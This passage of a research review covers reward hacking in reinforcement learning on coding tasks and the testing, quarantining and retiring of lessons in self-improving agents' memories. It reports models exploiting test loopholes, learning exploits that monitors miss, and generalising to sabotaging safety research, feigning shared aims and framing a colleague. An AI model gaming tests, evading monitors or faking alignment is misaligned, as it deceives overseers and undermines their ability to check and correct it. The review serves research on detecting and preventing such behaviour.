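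The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The upper limit of the estimated gap on those tasks was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set. The leak inflated the training score but had almost no measurable effect on ability.

The original tests were not sound, so their quality doesn't explain this result. On tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Faults in the added tests caused some of these failures, so Zhang also audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them. About 48% were wrong, with a plausible range of 36% to 61%.

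But the share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests didn't grow during training, even in a longer run of 800 steps. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from the untrained models produced the typical wrong output at least as often as those from the trained models on 9 of the 11 tasks examined most closely. Zhang's explanation is that the leaky tests kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to look for loopholes.

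The result may differ from Countdown-Code's because the exploit there was more reusable. In Countdown-Code, a model that has learned to rewrite the test can do so on every puzzle. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so no single habit would exploit them all. In the largest group of repeated mistakes, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

Two other small models reproduced the main pattern. But all three had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at finding common weaknesses in a test suite. Training on the original tests may also have done some local damage. The first model improved 1.6 points less on new tasks of the leaky kind after this training, but the result was exploratory and the other two models didn't clearly show it.

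### Removing and penalising exploits

The surest remedy is to keep exploits out of the training data, if developers can recognise them. Khalifa and colleagues compared this with three other approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that had learned to exploit the test from o4-mini's examples:

| Remedy | Exploitation | True performance | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exploits from the examples | Near zero | Rose to about 78% | An exact check of every example, once |
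| Penalise exploits during reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving | A detector that runs during training |
| Tell the model not to tamper with the test | Below 20% | About 40% with a mild warning, zero with a strict one | No detector |
| Ask for the exploit during training, then remove the request | Near zero without the request | Fell, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the loophole |

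Removing the exploits gave the highest true performance. This requires a better check than the one they passed, but developers have to run it only once, on a fixed set of examples. That one-time check can't catch exploits that the model discovers later, during reinforcement learning.

Penalizing exploits can reduce them. In the experiment, an exploit received a reward of $1-p$ instead of 1, with $p$ set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, and the benefit carried over to other tasks. The share of flagged programs on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. Exploits were unusually easy to detect here because each one changed a file in a way that a simple comparison would reveal.

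The results are much weaker with less accurate detectors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could replace the function that ran the tests. They tried two kinds of monitor: a language model that judged each solution, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They ran each setting ten times. With a simple penalty for flagged solutions, the model still learned the exploit in most runs.

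Accuracy alone doesn't explain this. The researchers also simulated monitors by taking perfect labels and reversing some at random. These did as well as the real monitors or better at stopping exploits, even when they were less accurate. A passing program earned 3.5 points, and a flagged exploit kept only 0.5. With a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns an average of

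$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

points, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Honest work therefore paid better. The real monitors made mistakes in patterns, and the model learned to produce exploits of the kinds they missed.

A monitor can let many more exploits through over time if it always misses the same ones. Suppose it catches 90% of the exploits in the first table. After three rounds, exploits fall to about 0.005% of solutions if the monitor misses the other 10% at random. If it always misses the same 10%, they make up about 0.5%, a hundred times as many, and their share then grows because they pass both the verifier and the monitor.

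Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Stronger penalties suppressed more exploitation, but at the strongest setting, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers. A model that often succeeds without an exploit has less to gain from using one, and training on easier problems reduced the share of runs that learned the exploit from 100% to 60%, even without a monitor.

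Developers can also leave flagged solutions out of training instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but some runs still learned exploits that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

The improvements partly carried over to two other tasks. In one, the model learned to agree with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis, and in the other it learned to pad biographies with invented facts. Better-designed judges reduced both behaviours to the levels seen without the loophole or before training. The improved probe worked on the medical task but lowered the rate of invented facts in the biographies by only 9 percentage points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method completely removed exploitation without affecting performance.

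Another option is to use an accurate but expensive verifier for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated one with their faulty verifier. Using the accurate verifier on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateau, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent collapse. Even then, although accuracy recovered, the models usually kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

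*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a coding model, describes an attempt to change the habit directly. In early experiments, the model sometimes found a published fix for a bug and copied it. For such cases, the developers had the model reflect on the faulty step in its reasoning, revise it and continue from the task description. They added the corrected records to the training data and found that the model's behaviour improved. They also screened the training tasks for loopholes and audited the model throughout training.

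### Clean answers that still teach the habit

Removing every exploit from the examples worked on Countdown-Code, but a model can also learn from the reasoning that leads to an honest answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test each and instructed it to pass the tests even if that meant adding a special case for the wrong one. The model added the special case in 28% of its answers.

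The researchers kept only the honest answers and checked by hand that none contained a special case. They then trained the model on these answers without the instruction that had encouraged exploits. On new problems of the same kind, the model exploited the tests more often than before. When they left the instruction in during training, it exploited the tests less than before.

The reasoning before the answers probably explains this. Half of the records mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one record, the model considered adding a special case to pass the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct function first. The final program had no special case, but training on this record also reinforced the thought of cheating.

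Other OpenAI models also exploited the tests more when trained on these records with the instruction removed than with it left in, though the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini. This makes it less likely that the cause was a hidden pattern only the original model could pick up. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the effect explains why leading models exploit tests.

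The mismatch in instructions is also unusual, but an agent could create a similar mismatch by accident. Suppose its working prompt puts heavy pressure on it to pass the tests, and developers later train on the records of its successful runs with a simpler prompt. A filter that examines only the final programs would miss information in the records about how to get a pass.

### From exploits to broader misalignment

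Learning to exploit loopholes may change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks that contained them. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with loopholes. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to exploit the tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

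Jose and Stastny reproduced the broader effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to get around the tests. They also measured its behaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Runs that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned at about the time they learned it, while runs that never learned to do so didn't.

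Inoculation prompting, the last approach in the table above, worked best in both studies. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. This is meant to make the model treat the exploit as following an instruction, so that it is less likely to adopt it as a general way of behaving. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the inoculated models still learned to exploit the tests, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to do so.

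Inoculation keeps the request to pass by any means in the training data, which gives the model a reason for the behaviour. GPT-4o-mini received that request when it wrote its answers, but the training data did not include it, so the model learned to think about exploits without being asked.

The evidence for inoculation is mixed, however. Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. On Countdown-Code, inoculation nearly eliminated the exploit once the request was removed, but the model solved fewer puzzles than it did with penalties or clean examples. Naming the loophole in the request also helped, but developers can do that only if they already know about it.

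To avoid changing the prompts, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as a helpful way to reveal weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of exploits and defended that view when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, the models trained on these documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read them. A model's stated view of exploits was therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from using them.

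Accidental exploits may not have the same broader effects. Jose and Stastny's model had hints on how to get around the tests, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's trial looked like honest attempts. Zhang notes that these programs lack the cheating that seems to drive broader misalignment, though the trial didn't test for such misalignment. A model trained on half-finished kernels that it treated as complete might only learn to write bad kernels.

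## Does it help to test a lesson before it is stored?

Removing exploits before training gave the best results on Countdown-Code. Developers can do something similar for an agent's memory by requiring every lesson to pass a test before the agent can retrieve it.

The obvious test is to retry the original task with the lesson available. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that Voyager checks only whether a new skill completes its own task, not whether the skill makes the agent worse at other tasks.

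Passing the original task again is weak evidence for a lesson because the same verifier grades both attempts. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a function that should return a word from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position doesn't exist. The tests try positions 0, 2, 3 and 4. A repair that guards only against positions that are too high passes all four, but at position −1 it returns the last word instead of the default. If an agent stored the lesson "check the upper limit before looking up an item", the lesson would pass these tests every time.

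Testing a lesson by replaying the original task can slightly raise the share of exploits among stored lessons, because exploits always pass and some sound lessons fail. Repeated filtering of training data can have the same effect.

### What else a gate can test

A lesson is meant for tasks other than the one it came from, so a gate can test it on those:

| Test | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
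| Related tasks with different details | The lesson works only for the original task's values |
| Similar-looking tasks where the lesson shouldn't apply | The lesson lacks a condition that should limit it |
| Tasks the agent already solves | The lesson disrupts something that worked |
| The lesson together with others in memory | Lessons that are harmless alone give conflicting advice |

All of these tests require running the agent, which gives evidence that reviewers can't get from reading logs, even when two different models must approve a lesson.

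But testing a lesson on a different task isn't enough if the loophole is in the checking. The invented rule to launch half the usual number of threads would pass on every kernel for which the harness left the right answer in memory. Clearing the memory before a single test would expose the flaw.

### A skill library that grew too large

Shang and colleagues tested a gate on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. They used 50 tasks for learning, 14 for the gate and 25 for a final test. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted the 50 learning tasks three times with its stored skills in the prompt, and a model then wrote new skills from the logs. The researchers compared a version that stored every new skill with one that used their gates, called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper.

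| Round | Success without gates | Skills in use | Success with gates | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With only three general, human-written skills, the agent solved 46% of the tasks. After five rounds without gates, it had 179 skills but solved only four percentage points more. Its success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 53% in the second round to 35% in the fifth, the same as with the three human-written skills.

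The fall from 62% to 50% is six tasks out of 50. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in each round is about 30 points wide, and they rely instead on the shapes of the two curves, arguing that chance couldn't make one rise and fall while the other keeps rising. That claim is too strong, because they report only one sequence of rounds for each version, and early luck can affect every later round. Even the position of the peak is unclear, because the results by difficulty level add up to 31 solved tasks in round two and 30 in round three, the reverse of the published totals.

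The curve also does not show why performance fell. Flawed skills could have caused the drop, but so could the distraction of having 179 skills in one prompt. Testing a library of the same size with only sound skills would help separate these explanations.

### Deleting the culprits

Shang and colleagues then identified eight harmful skills in the final library and deleted them. Success rose by 1.7 points, which is 14% of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. They also give 17%, which comes from rounding to 2 points out of 12. In a set of 50 tasks, 1.7 points is less than one task.

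Their explanation is that the flaws had already spread. If $M_{r-1}$ is the library after the previous round and $S_r$ is the set of skills written in round $r$, then without a gate

$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup S_r, \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the process that writes skills. The second part means that the new skills depend on the old library. A skill written while a flawed one is in view can repeat its reasoning without mentioning it, so deleting the original leaves the copy in place. In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts in Git led to two more in the next round, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original, the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks.

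They express the argument as an inequality. Let $R$ be the success rate with a given library, $s$ a flawed skill, and $\mathrm{desc}(s)$ the later skills that descend from it. Then

$$R(M \setminus \{s\}) < R\big(M \setminus (\{s\} \cup \mathrm{desc}(s))\big)$$

so deleting the skill alone is worse than deleting it with its descendants. Shang and colleagues say this holds whenever at least one descendant inherited the flaw. But a descendant may also contain good advice, and losing that advice could cost more than removing the flaw gains. The inequality is therefore something to test rather than a theorem.

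In their experiment, the inequality held. Deleting the flawed skills and their descendants recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 points. This required knowing each skill's lineage, which ordinary libraries don't record. It also required a narrow definition of a descendant. The agent's prompt contained its whole library, so if every skill written with a flawed first-round skill in view had counted as a descendant, the cleanup would have deleted everything from the second round on.

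A developer who had kept a copy of the round-three library could restore it and return to about 62%, losing the 74 skills added since. If the library recorded when each skill was added, the developer could do this without the copy. Shang and colleagues call the damage "structurally irreversible" and say that no later operation can restore the earlier state, but this isn't literally true for a library of text files. Removing the inherited flaws while keeping the good skills written alongside them is harder. Lineage records would make that easier, and without them it looks impractical but not impossible.

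The 5.6 points that the larger cleanup didn't recover aren't proof of permanent damage either, because the library may have contained harmful skills that nobody identified, or too many skills.

Shang and colleagues compare their gates only with deletion. A more direct test of whether timing matters would run all 179 skills through the same gates after the fifth round. If the filtered library reached 72%, the only advantage of testing before storage would be avoiding the bad rounds in between. A result well below 72% would make the lineage argument much stronger.

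### Two gates

In the gated version, a new skill is at first on record but invisible to the agent. To pass the first gate, it must meet three requirements:

- **Format.** A program checks that the skill has all the required fields.
- **Replay.** The agent works on the 14 gating tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate mustn't fall. A tie is enough, because a skill that makes no difference alone may help in combination.
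- **Review.** A language model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.

The second gate selects skills that work well together. It starts with an empty set and adds the skill that seems to improve joint performance most, then repeats until no remaining skill helps. It measures performance by averaging three replays on the same 14 tasks. Testing every combination would take too long, since 15 skills can form 32,768 sets. Only the selected skills enter the agent's prompt.

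Shang and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the five rounds:

| Version | Success in round 5 | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both gates | 72% | 37 |
| Without the format check | 70% | 37 |
| Without the model's review | 68% | 40 |
| Without joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| Without replay | 62% | 45 |

Replay seems to matter most, as expected, because it is the only check in the first gate based on what the agent does. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Removing replay reduced the number of tasks solved by five, and removing the format check reduced it by one.

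Without joint selection, the agent had 21 more skills and solved four fewer tasks. Shang and colleagues attribute this to skills that are fine alone but conflict when used together. Some of the 21 might also have been harmful alone and passed the replay by luck, in which case joint selection gave a second chance to catch them.

The gates and the final score both used the benchmark's own checks. A skill that exploited a weakness common to many tasks would therefore have raised the replay score and entered the library. The experiment shows that a gate can keep out skills that make an agent fail its tests, but not that it can keep out exploits.

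### What 14 tasks can reveal

A small set of gating tasks can miss rare problems, just as a small set of trusted examples can. If a bad skill affects one task in 20, there is about a 49% chance ($0.95^{14}$) that none of 14 randomly chosen tasks tests it.

Chance also affects the results of tests that do apply. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on every gating task and gets three tries at each, with and without the skill. With 42 attempts on each side, a skill that has no effect would appear harmful about 46% of the time. The replay would pass about a fifth of the skills that lower the success rate by ten percentage points, and reject about 15% of those that raise it by the same amount. Actual error rates may be lower, because an agent almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so its results vary less by chance.

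The final 72% also needs caution because it comes from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills. On the 25 test tasks, which neither the skill writer nor the gates had used, the same model solved 8 (32%) with the handwritten skills and 11 (44%) with the gated library. The plausible range for the second figure is 27% to 63%. Even if the library gained three tasks and lost none, chance alone would move all three in the same direction a quarter of the time.

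Four other models also improved on these tasks with the same library, by two to four tasks each. This makes a real benefit more likely, but all five results depend on one library and the same 25 tasks. Shang and colleagues didn't test the ungated library on those tasks, so the results don't show whether the gates helped.

That comparison used 200 short exercises from another benchmark, in which a model turns a request into a single command. The success rate was 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The gated library solved only seven more exercises than the ungated one, a difference well within the margin of error. Even the ungated library helped here, although it appeared to hurt performance on longer tasks.

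### Lessons that apply too widely

The 14 gating tasks were the same for every skill. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses tests to suit each lesson, including tests designed to make the lesson fail.

They first measured how much each lesson changed the agent's average score without a gate, on four groups of tasks: the original task and slight variations of it, related tasks, similar-looking tasks where the lesson shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent had solved before. Many lessons helped on the related tasks but did harm on the similar-looking ones, and broad lessons did the most harm.

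When Tang and colleagues added lessons to the memory one after another, errors accumulated, especially if they kept only the lessons that improved the original task. Testing a lesson only on that task before storing it can therefore give false confidence.

Their own gate requires each lesson to state a condition, an action, an expected effect and a way to check for it. In one example, the condition is that a user wants a round-trip flight and has given the origin, destination and dates. The action is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. Without the condition, this advice would spoil a search for a one-way flight.

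By default, the gate tries each lesson on 8 related tasks, 16 tasks designed to expose overuse, and 16 that the agent already solves. The lesson must raise the score on related tasks by at least three points and fail at most 5% of the overuse tests. It must not lower the score on solved tasks by more than one point on average.

If a lesson helps on related tasks but fails elsewhere, the system tries once to narrow the condition for using it. It looks for a simple rule that separates the cases where the lesson was safe from those where it failed, then tests the narrower lesson. These tests have to be new, because the system fitted the condition to the old failures. Narrowing can't fix a lesson that is wrong everywhere. For the half-thread rule, the only accurate condition would be that the right answer is already in memory.

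In one run, the gate stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on related tasks but had failed, on average, 22.8% of the overuse tests. A gate that tested only for improvement would have stored those 101 as well.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate. They counted a stored lesson as harmful if it lowered performance on separate tasks:

| Version | Harmful share of stored lessons | WebArena tasks solved |
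|---|---|---|
| Complete gate | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| Without narrowing | 4.4% | 37.1% |
| Without tests on solved tasks | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| Without tests on related tasks | 8.2% | 36.8% |
| A language model's judgment in place of the verifiers | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| Without overuse tests | 10.6% | 37.4% |

Without narrowing, the harmful share barely changed, but the agent solved fewer tasks. Narrowing therefore seems to help mainly by saving useful lessons that the gate would otherwise reject.

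The limits are less strict than they sound. One failure in 16 is more than 5%, so a lesson has to pass every overuse test. But a lesson that goes wrong in one such case out of ten still has an 18.5% chance ($0.9^{16}$) of passing them all. It takes 59 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Choosing tests to suit each lesson helps. With eight tests per lesson, Tang and colleagues found about twice as many bad lessons this way as with tests chosen at random.

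### Who verified the attempt?

Zep, a company whose service learns skills from customers' agents, doesn't run new skills before admitting them. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning by Doing* that running one would require a safe copy of the customer's software and the passwords to use it. Customers can require tests that they run themselves, and a failed test blocks the skill. Otherwise, Zep relies on evidence from the attempts it learned the skill from.

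A step in a new skill must come from a successful attempt with "strong verification", meaning that a tool, an authorised person or an outside system confirmed the result. The agent can report its own success, but Zep records that as weaker evidence, whatever the agent calls it. An outside system must first register as a verifier. If two verifiers disagree about an attempt, Zep doesn't automatically admit skills based on it.

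One model then proposes a skill and cites the recorded events that support each part. A program confirms that the events exist, and a second model judges whether they support the proposal. Scanners check for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output, since an attacker might have planted them. By default, a skill that passes these checks goes into use without human approval.

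"Strong" therefore describes who checked the result, not how well. Chalef and colleagues say that Zep confirms where a verification came from but doesn't prove that it is true. The flawed kernel harness could register as an outside system, and an unfinished kernel that passed it would have strong verification.

Chalef and colleagues had a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt tasks from three benchmarks. Three cheaper models then did the same tasks with and without the skills drawn from those attempts. Success rates were higher with the skills in all 26 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning effort, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

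Most of this gain came from repeating tasks that the strong model had solved. On a set of banking tasks, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on tasks the strong model had solved in all four attempts, and 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved. AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, has three versions of each task with different details. When a skill drew on the strong model's record of the same version, scores rose by 5.9 to 22.2 points. On the other versions, scores changed by −1.4 to 2.1 points, except in one model setting, which gained 9.0.

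These results are useful for a company whose agents repeat the same work, but the tests were close to a replay of the original task. A fourth experiment gives better evidence of transfer. A small model learned skills from household chores in some simulated rooms and then did chores in new ones. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4%, or from 74.6% to 82.8% when its prompt already included an example of the right kind of chore. None of the experiments included skills from unverified attempts, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on verification.

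Some verified skills also did harm. On a benchmark of office tasks, each combination of model and effort gained 73 to 94 tasks but lost 14 to 32. An AppWorld failure shows how this can happen. One version of a task concerned songs that a user had "liked and downloaded", and another concerned songs the user had "liked or downloaded". Zep's system merged the two versions into one skill that kept only one of the rules. Both original attempts could have been correct and properly verified, but testing the finished skill on both versions would have exposed the mistake.

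### What a gate costs

A strict gate rejects some good lessons. In round two of the Terminal-Bench experiment, the gated agent was slightly behind the ungated one. Shang and colleagues accept that their gates exclude some harmless skills. Tang and colleagues found that a very cautious gate admitted little harm but also produced much less improvement. Losing a good lesson matters most for rare tasks, where an agent may wait a long time for another chance to learn it. Zep therefore admits skills based on a single task, but ranks them lower in searches.

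Testing lessons before storing them takes more computation than it first appears. Shang and colleagues say that their replay needs no calls to a language model, but the agent being replayed is itself a language model. Trying each gating task just once takes 14 attempts per skill, while a whole round of learning takes 150. If a round produced 35 new skills, as the first ungated round did, testing them all would take 490 attempts.

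Testing saves some tokens later because a smaller library makes each prompt shorter. In the last round, the gated agent used about 0.94 million tokens per attempt and the ungated one used 1.19 million. The 490 test attempts used about 0.9 million tokens each, so the savings would offset them after roughly 1,800 later attempts, without counting the benefit of solving more tasks.

Tang and colleagues' gate can require more testing per lesson. It runs 40 tests by default, each with and without the lesson, and an agent may propose three lessons after every task. One completed task could therefore lead to 240 test attempts, although reusing earlier results could avoid some of them.

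### When a hidden test wears out

Reusing the same hidden tests for every decision saves computation but makes them less reliable. Keeping the scores secret, as the sealed audit of Atari programs did, doesn't fully solve this.

Lu shows why with a simple example. Suppose a hidden test consists of one task chosen at random from eight, and each of eight candidate agents can do only one of the tasks, a different one for each agent. The first candidate has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If it fails, only seven tasks could be the hidden one, so the second has a one-in-seven chance. If the first seven all fail, the eighth is certain to pass. The gate therefore always ends up accepting an agent that can do only one of the eight tasks, even though nobody has seen the test.

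Testing each candidate on a new random task would keep its chance of passing at one in eight. But the chance that at least one of the eight candidates passes would still be 66%.

The same problem affects gates that select the best of many skills. Suppose 15 skills have no effect, and the agent makes 42 attempts with each, with a 50% chance of success on every attempt. On average, the skill with the highest success rate will appear to raise success by about 13 percentage points. The Terminal-Bench gates used the same 14 tasks in all five rounds, so some of the selected skills may have scored well on those tasks by chance rather than because they were useful.

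Lu's remedy is to use new tests for each decision and to divide an overall error allowance among the decisions. For a 5% chance of any wrong acceptance in 100 decisions, each decision can have a chance of only 0.05%. Lu gives a rule for comparing a new version of an agent with the old one on $m$ new tasks. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\bar{Y}$ is the average difference between the two versions, the system accepts the new version only when

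$$\bar{Y} > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, and $b$ accounts for differences between the tests and real use. With 16 tasks, $\delta$ at 5%, and $\tau$ and $b$ at zero, the new version has to win on at least 13 tasks if there are no ties. If this is one of 100 decisions that share the 5%, the new version has to win on all 16.

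Smaller improvements need many more test tasks. Under Lu's rule, a measured gain of ten points would pass only with about 600 new tasks for a single decision, or about 1,500 if it were one of 100 decisions. The rule is deliberately cautious, and a method designed for a particular kind of score could need fewer tasks, but the gates described here used only 14 to 40 per decision.

Running more tests cannot make up for a wrong value of $b$. Lu gives the example of a test that always favours the new version, even though that version is worse in real use. More results from such a test only increase confidence in the wrong choice.

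## Can a bad lesson be quarantined or retired once it is stored?

A gate with 14 or 40 test tasks will let some bad lessons through, so an agent also needs a way to deal with them later. Developers have four main options:

| Measure | What changes for the agent | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rank | The item turns up less often in searches | A score for each item |
| Quarantine | The item stays on file, but the agent can't see it until someone clears or removes it | The item's status, the reason for suspicion, and a test that would settle it |
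| Retirement | The agent stops using the item because of how it performed | Every task on which the agent had the item in view, with the result |
| Removal of descendants | Lessons that came from the item go too | Lineage, meaning which earlier items were in view when each lesson was written |

Lowering an item's rank is the mildest and least reliable measure. If the invented half-thread rule is the only skill about element-wise operations, a search may still return it for those tasks.

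A bad lesson can be quarantined or retired without being deleted. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version of a memory and leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. But an agent gets no new evidence about a lesson it never sees, so a quarantine meant to be temporary becomes permanent unless someone deliberately tests the lesson.

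### The poor record of self-written skills

Much of the interest in retirement comes from SkillsBench, the benchmark on which repeated rewriting damaged expert skills. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), human-curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points in the first version of SkillsBench, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. Later papers often describe the second result as no gain.

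The current version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to self-written skills. It reports that curated skills raised scores by 16.6 points across 18 combinations of model and agent software. On the three combinations also tested with self-written skills, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

Bad advice was only one of the causes. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. In another case, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had produced an answer. One skill did mislead the agent by stating that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which made the resulting mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Even that case isn't clear-cut, because the benchmark's developers later changed the verifier to also accept the millimetre reading.

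The clearest success for a self-written skill was also suspect, because the agent had listed in it the exact page elements that the verifier would check. The skill therefore worked as an answer key for one task.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, blame the poor results on libraries that grow without anyone removing bad skills. They define library drift as the point at which a library makes an agent do worse than it would with no skills. This can happen, but SkillsBench is weak evidence for it because its agents wrote skills for one task before attempting it, then used only those skills, so no library had time to grow. Better-written skills can also improve results. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports 60.7% with automatically optimised skills, 56.4% with human-curated ones and 42.9% with ordinary self-written ones.

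### A library with a retirement rule

Zhang and colleagues propose Ratchet, a system that writes skills from failures. For each programming task, a model chooses at most one stored skill, and the agent writes a program in a single attempt. When the agent fails a training task, a critic labels the cause. Once three failures share a cause, a model writes a skill about it, following a short guide to how skills should look. Claude Opus 4.7 plays all of these roles.

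Each skill has a score based on the tasks where the agent used it:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{trials}}$$

The system retires a skill if, after at least 100 trials, its score is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45% or less. It also allows at most 50 active skills and removes the one with the lowest score when a new skill would exceed that cap.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MBPP+, which adds many more tests to the Python exercises in MBPP. They discarded the tasks that the model solved in all five preliminary attempts and drew 100 from the rest, 60 for learning and 40 for measuring success. Over 100 rounds, the success rate on the 40 held-out tasks rose from 0.258 (about 10 tasks) to an average of 0.584 (about 23 tasks) in the last ten rounds. All three runs improved by a similar amount.

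The held-out tasks weren't entirely separate from the system. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper on the same work, explains that the system restores an earlier library if the held-out score stays well below its best for five rounds. The paper also reports a gain of 22 points on real software repairs, but that figure is optimistic because it comes from the best of 20 rounds.

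### Which parts mattered

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and repeated the three runs:

| Version | Change in held-out success, in points | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | +32.8 | 50 |
| Skills written but never shown to the agent | +0.2 | 42 |
| Best search result always shown | +7.7 | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 | 50 |
| Early, strict retirement | −1.9 | 2 |
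| Cap of 100 skills | +31.7 | 100 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +37.4 | 50 |
| No check for topics already covered | +36.3 | 50 |
| Guide rewritten every ten rounds | +37.2 | 50 |

Letting a model decline every skill made a large difference, and so did the writing guide. The duplicate checks didn't help. Doubling the cap barely changed the average gain, but gains varied much more, from 17.2 to 44.0 points.

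Retiring skills early eliminated the benefit. In that version, the system retired a skill after only 20 trials if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. A skill with a true success rate of 60% has about a 24% chance of failing that test through bad luck, compared with about 0.2% for the normal test after 100 trials. The strict rule left only two skills, and the agent used a skill on 19% of tasks.

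Zhang and colleagues call the result active harm because success ended below its starting level in all three runs. But that drop is less than one task in 40, so the loss of the whole 32.8-point gain is the firmer finding. The strict version also changed both the number of trials and the required score, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from acting early.

More importantly, the experiment had no version without retirement, so it shows that a bad retirement rule can ruin a library but not that a good one improves it. It also had no version in which the library could grow without limit. The ungated library that Shang and colleagues tested on command-line tasks is closer to that case, although its decline had several possible causes.

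The score is flawed because it doesn't account for how hard the tasks are. The system retires a skill that raises success from 26% to 40% on hard tasks, because it scores −0.20, but keeps one that lowers success from 90% to 60% on easy tasks, because it scores +0.20.

This also undermines the paper's guarantee that a library can't fall far below the no-skill level. The proof assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of how much a skill changes the success rate, but the score is biased even with a perfect grader. The guarantee is also very loose, since the standard settings allow a fall of 35 percentage points, which is more than the agent's starting success rate of 25.8%.

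### Comparing tasks with and without the skill

The obvious correction is to run the same tasks with and without each skill. If the agent does clearly worse with a skill, that is good evidence of harm. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the model may already be able to do what the skill teaches, or it may fail with or without the skill.

In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a published rule that retires a skill when the difference between the model's scores with and without it is below 10 points. Some skills were for abilities their main model lacked both with and without help. The rule removed 45% of these, while retiring a skill only when the model did well without it removed 14%. These skills may need repair, and retiring them would wrongly record that the model no longer needs them.

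Reliable comparisons of results with and without a skill also require many tasks. *FlowEvo* (2026), which withholds skills on some tasks to make this comparison, suppressed a skill for moving two household objects after the agent had succeeded on 2 of 14 tasks with it and 1 of 3 without it. If the one success without the skill had been a failure, the skill would have looked helpful. The agent then stopped collecting results with the skill, which could have corrected the decision.

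*EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a system that retires a skill after a sustained decline in its success on fixed tasks, measured against its success when it was admitted. The system keeps the retired skill as an inactive draft for later revision. This catches a skill that stops working, such as instructions for an old version of a program, but misses one that has exploited the same loophole since it was admitted, because its success does not decline.

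### When the judge passes the failures

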